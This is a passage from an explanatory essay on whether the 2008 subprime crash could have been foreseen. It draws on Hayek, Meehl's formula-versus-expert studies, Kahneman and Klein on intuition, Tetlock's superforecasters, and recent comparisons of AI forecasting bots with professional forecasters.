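Hayek's argument applies to subprime lending, because the soft information that Rajan and colleagues think lenders stopped collecting was local knowledge. But it fits Burry poorly, because he read tables summarizing thousands of loans, the sort of statistics that Hayek thought would leave local knowledge out. And a mortgage broker in one town could not see that house prices were about to fall across the country.

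In 2006, protection against defaults on mortgage bonds got cheaper while the loans behind the bonds were going bad. Hayek did not claim that prices work perfectly, but in this case they misled the people who relied on them.

### Skills that are hard to put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can tell, and gave riding a bicycle as one example. A rider who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and a formula from physics describes how sharp the turn must be at a given speed and angle. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi concluded that explicit rules cannot fully replace a skill.

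People can make good forecasts using skills they cannot explain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then wrote a course to teach the signs to new nurses.

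The investors who shorted subprime could explain their reasoning. Burry set his out in long letters, Lippmann put his into a presentation, and Pellegrini fit his on one chart.

### Option traders and the textbook formula

Haug and Taleb (2011) take their example from finance in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*. The Black-Scholes-Merton formula gives the price of an option from the share price, the price at which the option's owner may buy or sell the share, the time until the option expires, the interest rate and the standard deviation of the share's returns. In the 1970s, economists showed that a trader could in theory cancel the risk of an option by constantly buying and selling the share.

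Haug and Taleb argue that option traders already had a formula like Black-Scholes-Merton and that the economists only supplied a new justification for it. They say traders have used their own rules of thumb since at least 1902. Modern traders also enter a different standard deviation for different options on the same share, which contradicts the theory behind the formula.

One of the older rules links the price of an option to buy with the price of an option to sell. Suppose a share costs $100, and both options have an exercise price of $100 and the same expiry date. The option to buy costs $8 and the option to sell costs $5. A trader buys the share and the option to sell, and sells the option to buy, for a net cost of $97. At expiry the trader receives $100 whatever the share price is, so the profit is a certain $3, ignoring interest and dividends. Traders competing for that profit push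 the two option prices together without having to forecast the share price.

Changing the standard deviation involves a forecast. For a one-year right to sell a $100 share at $60, ignoring interest, the formula gives a price of about 3 cents if the standard deviation is 20 percent. A trader who thinks crashes are more common than a bell curve implies can enter 35 percent for this option alone, which raises the price to about 86 cents. Traders began charging much more for such protection after the stock-market crash of October 1987. CDO analysts could have raised their default correlations in the same way, but they had not lived through a comparable crash in mortgage bonds.

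Haug and Taleb make a good case that traders did not need theory to trade options. Their case against formulas is weaker, since a trader who adjusts one number in a formula is still using it. In *Science in Finance IX*, Wilmott, who had criticized the Black-Scholes model for 15 years, defends it as "remarkably robust" even when its assumptions fail. This evidence does not show that option traders could predict when a crash would come.

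### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes. He first counted one study as a win for the experts, but after he corrected its scoring, the rule had done at least as well as the experts in every study.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several of these studies. The earliest, from 1928, covered 3,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois. To predict who would succeed on parole, a sociologist counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, were favorable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting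 which prisoners would succeed but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only their school grades and an aptitude test did about as well for women and better for men.

Another early study compared two ways of predicting how well 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists were right in about 45 percent of cases. A scale that added up 30 ratings was right in about 81 percent, although many of the ratings were rather vague clinical judgements. The practitioners evidently noticed useful things about their patients but were poor at combining them into a forecast.

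Grove later led a much larger review, which Grove and Meehl summarize. It covered 136 studies of health and human behavior and included a few outcomes such as company bankruptcies. They counted a method as better if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 60 and 50 percent correct.

| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Formula better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Expert better | 8 |

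The version published in 2000 splits the studies almost the same way, into 63, 65 and 8. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Their training and experience made little or no difference. The eight studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the experts' extra information.

Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's decisions and applied it to new patients. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. If a clinician's judgements correlate at 0.8 with the equation, and the remaining variation is random noise, the clinician's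 correlation with the truth will be 80 percent of the equation's.

These results support using formulas to compare borrowers, and Kahneman and Klein list approving personal loans among the tasks that algorithms should take over. But a formula can rank borrowers correctly and still badly underestimate how many will default. Suppose it predicts default rates of 5 percent for one group and 10 percent for another, and the actual rates are 15 and 30 percent. A lender using the formula would still pick the safer group, but an investor in a BBB tranche would lose everything. Most of the studies in Grove's review tested predictions about individuals in fairly stable conditions, so they provide little evidence that a model will be accurate when lending standards and house prices are changing together.

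### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl did allow an exception. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he broke his leg this morning, we should ignore the formula. The injury is certain, the formula does not include it, and its consequence is clear.

Experts tend to see too many "broken legs", the rare facts that justify overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gets 80 out of 100 cases right, and an expert spots two real broken legs among its 20 mistakes. Reversing those two predictions raises the score to 82. But if the expert also reverses eight others chosen at random, the score falls to about 77. The rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied had a similar problem. The CDOs for which it adjusted its model's results most favorably later suffered the worst downgrades.

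Burry's reading of the loan files does not fit Meehl's exception well. The facts in the prospectuses were certain, but analysts' default models generally used the same kinds of information. The consequence of those facts was also unclear, because whether the bonds failed depended mainly on house prices. Burry's belief that lenders had run out of ways to loosen their terms went beyond the data, but it was a theory about credit rather than a decisive fact.

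In the 1990s, Vincent Daniel discovered that many apparent repayments of loans on manufactured homes were really defaults. Anyone who knew this had good reason to distrust a forecast that counted these defaults as ordinary repayments.

The CDO analysts also missed that all their BBB tranches depended on the same national house prices. This was close to what researchers call a "broken leg", a fact outside the model that should override its prediction. An investor who knew it could still forecast only that the tranches were likely to fail together if house prices fell nationally.

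### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to provide useful cues and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also concluded that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its reliability.

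An experienced fire commander meets both conditions, because a burning building often shows signs that it is about to collapse, and the commander soon finds out whether it does. A stock trader is in a much worse position, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Some feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of his ability to tell which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself.

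Experience is only a partly reliable guide to judging a loan pool. There were useful cues, as Eugene Xu's comparison of cities with fast and slow price growth showed, and thousands of past loans to learn from. But a loss could take a year or more to appear, and low losses during the boom misled lenders, because their own easy credit helped keep losses down by pushing up house prices. A lender who started in 2001 could therefore spend five years coming to believe that careless lending was safe. Someone who had also watched subprime lenders fail in the 1990s had better evidence. Fund managers who had worked through 1998 were more cautious, which is consistent with this.

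Kahneman and Klein say that formal models have requirements too: a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low risk that changing conditions will make the model obsolete. Default models met most of these requirements but not the last, and CDO models also lacked similar cases.

Timing a crash is far harder than judging a mortgage pool. In Schularick and Taylor's data, crises began in just under 4 percent of years, so someone who works for 30 years in one country will live through about one on average, which is far too little practice. The feedback is also unclear, since an investor who is two years early looks the same as one who is wrong. Neither Burry's confidence in 2005 nor that of most bankers was therefore evidence of whether a crash was coming. Statistical early-warning models can draw on the experience of many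 countries, but most of their alarms are still false.

Burry calculated his predicted date from the loan terms rather than relying on intuition, but one success cannot show how often this method would work.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for people who are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. A financial analyst, for example, may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are cheap. Many mortgage professionals fit this description. They could price early repayment or build a CDO, and it was easy for them and their clients to assume that they also understood house prices.

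### Specialists and generalists

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades studying experts' forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who gave advice or commentary for a living. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, and simple statistical rules beat both. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

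How experts reasoned affected their accuracy more than what they specialized in. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" to describe two styles of reasoning. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ones and change their minds more easily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field, probably because their knowledge helped them find more reasons to keep believing their theory.

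Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers ran a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. About an hour of training, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened, improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. Tetlock called the best 2 percent superforecasters. Few of them were specialists in the subjects they forecast. They mostly stayed near the top in later years, which is much stronger evidence of skill than a single bet against subprime, because most would have fallen back to the average if they had only been lucky.

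The superforecasters' method also suggests how a generalist could have approached the question in 2005. Real national house prices had started to fall twice in the previous 30 years. At that rate, the chance of another fall starting within three years was about 19 percent, well above the break-even probability of about 7 percent for protection on a BBB-minus tranche. So even a crude forecast could have justified the trade. But two past falls are little evidence for estimating a probability, and the right comparison is easier to pick in hindsight. A generalist would also have needed someone who understood tranches and swaps to explain why 19 percent was high.

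### Could mathematicians spot the next bubble?

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people like him try to identify bubbles. He argued that investors such as Paulson had probably succeeded through careful analysis, which other able people could learn to do. Those investors kept their analysis secret to profit from it. If outsiders had published similar work early on, more people would have bet against housing, and the bubble might have burst while it was smaller.

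Sinick thought mathematicians were well suited to this because they learn technical subjects quickly and are used to looking for flaws in arguments. His main example was James Simons, a prize-winning geometer who made about $10 billion in finance. Hardly any other mathematicians of that standing had tried, so Sinick suspected that some of them could do as well.

One reader objected that famous individuals prove little about mathematicians in general, and that looking at companies that hire mathematicians and retrain them for other work would be better. Another pointed out that finance already employed many mathematicians, including some who had built the models behind the AAA ratings. A third cited an economist friend who correctly predicted the technology bubble but lost a lot of money by shorting it too early.

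Others doubted that secrecy was the problem. An investor needs to keep quiet only until the trade is in place, and then has good reason to persuade other people. The subprime trade supports this objection, since Lippmann, Roubini and the mortgage analysts at UBS all explained the danger to clients or in public. One reader summed up a loan analyst's book about having predicted the crash by saying that nobody listened.

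The research supports about half of Sinick's proposal. Able outsiders can learn to make conditional forecasts, as Burry and Paulson's team did, and Meehl's work gives little reason to think years of experience are essential. But another reader doubted that mathematicians would predict house prices themselves any better than other people. Kahneman and Klein's conditions support this doubt, since mathematical ability does not make up for a lack of past crashes to learn from.

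### People and machines in forecasting tournaments

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on many short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

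| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either side was better. Choosing good bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

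Other comparisons have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville did not think AI was close to human performance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that it now is, and notes that a bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

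The short-sellers had to beat a market price, which is a harder test for a forecaster. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This makes the short-sellers' success look more impressive, but it also gives anyone who plans to imitate them reason to be cautious.

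Good results across many questions can also hide errors on the important ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning events given a 10 percent chance happened about 10 percent of the time. But they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

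### Why short questions reveal little about rare crises

A tournament needs many questions with clear answers that arrive soon. Typical questions in the spring 2026 season were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A forecaster who answers hundreds of these gets the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. Someone forecasting financial crises does not, so skill in tournaments may not carry over to predicting crises.

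It would also take a very long time to find out whether it did. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 4 percent a year, and one forecaster always says 4 percent while another always says 1 percent. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a crisis as 1 and no crisis as 0, so a lower score is better. The forecaster who says 1 percent scores better in every year without a crisis, on average 24 years out of 25, and much worse in a crisis year. On average, the accurate forecaster scores better by only 0.0009 a year. It would take nearly 700 years of forecasts to distinguish that advantage from chance by the usual standard of two standard errors.

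Researchers could shorten the wait by pooling data from many countries. Seventeen countries would provide 700 yearly observations in about 41 years, but crises often spread across borders, so these observations would contain less information than 700 independent ones.

Forecasting tournaments also give participants the questions, so they don't test the knowledge needed to come up with them. In 2005, few people thought to ask what would happen to a BBB tranche of a mortgage bond if house prices merely stopped rising. Asking that took knowledge of the bonds, which nobody needed to ask whether house prices would fall.

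Researchers cannot easily test current AI systems on the 2008 crisis. They could give a system only the data available in 2005 and ask it about the American housing market, but the system was almost certainly trained on later accounts of the crash, so a correct answer might only reflect that training.
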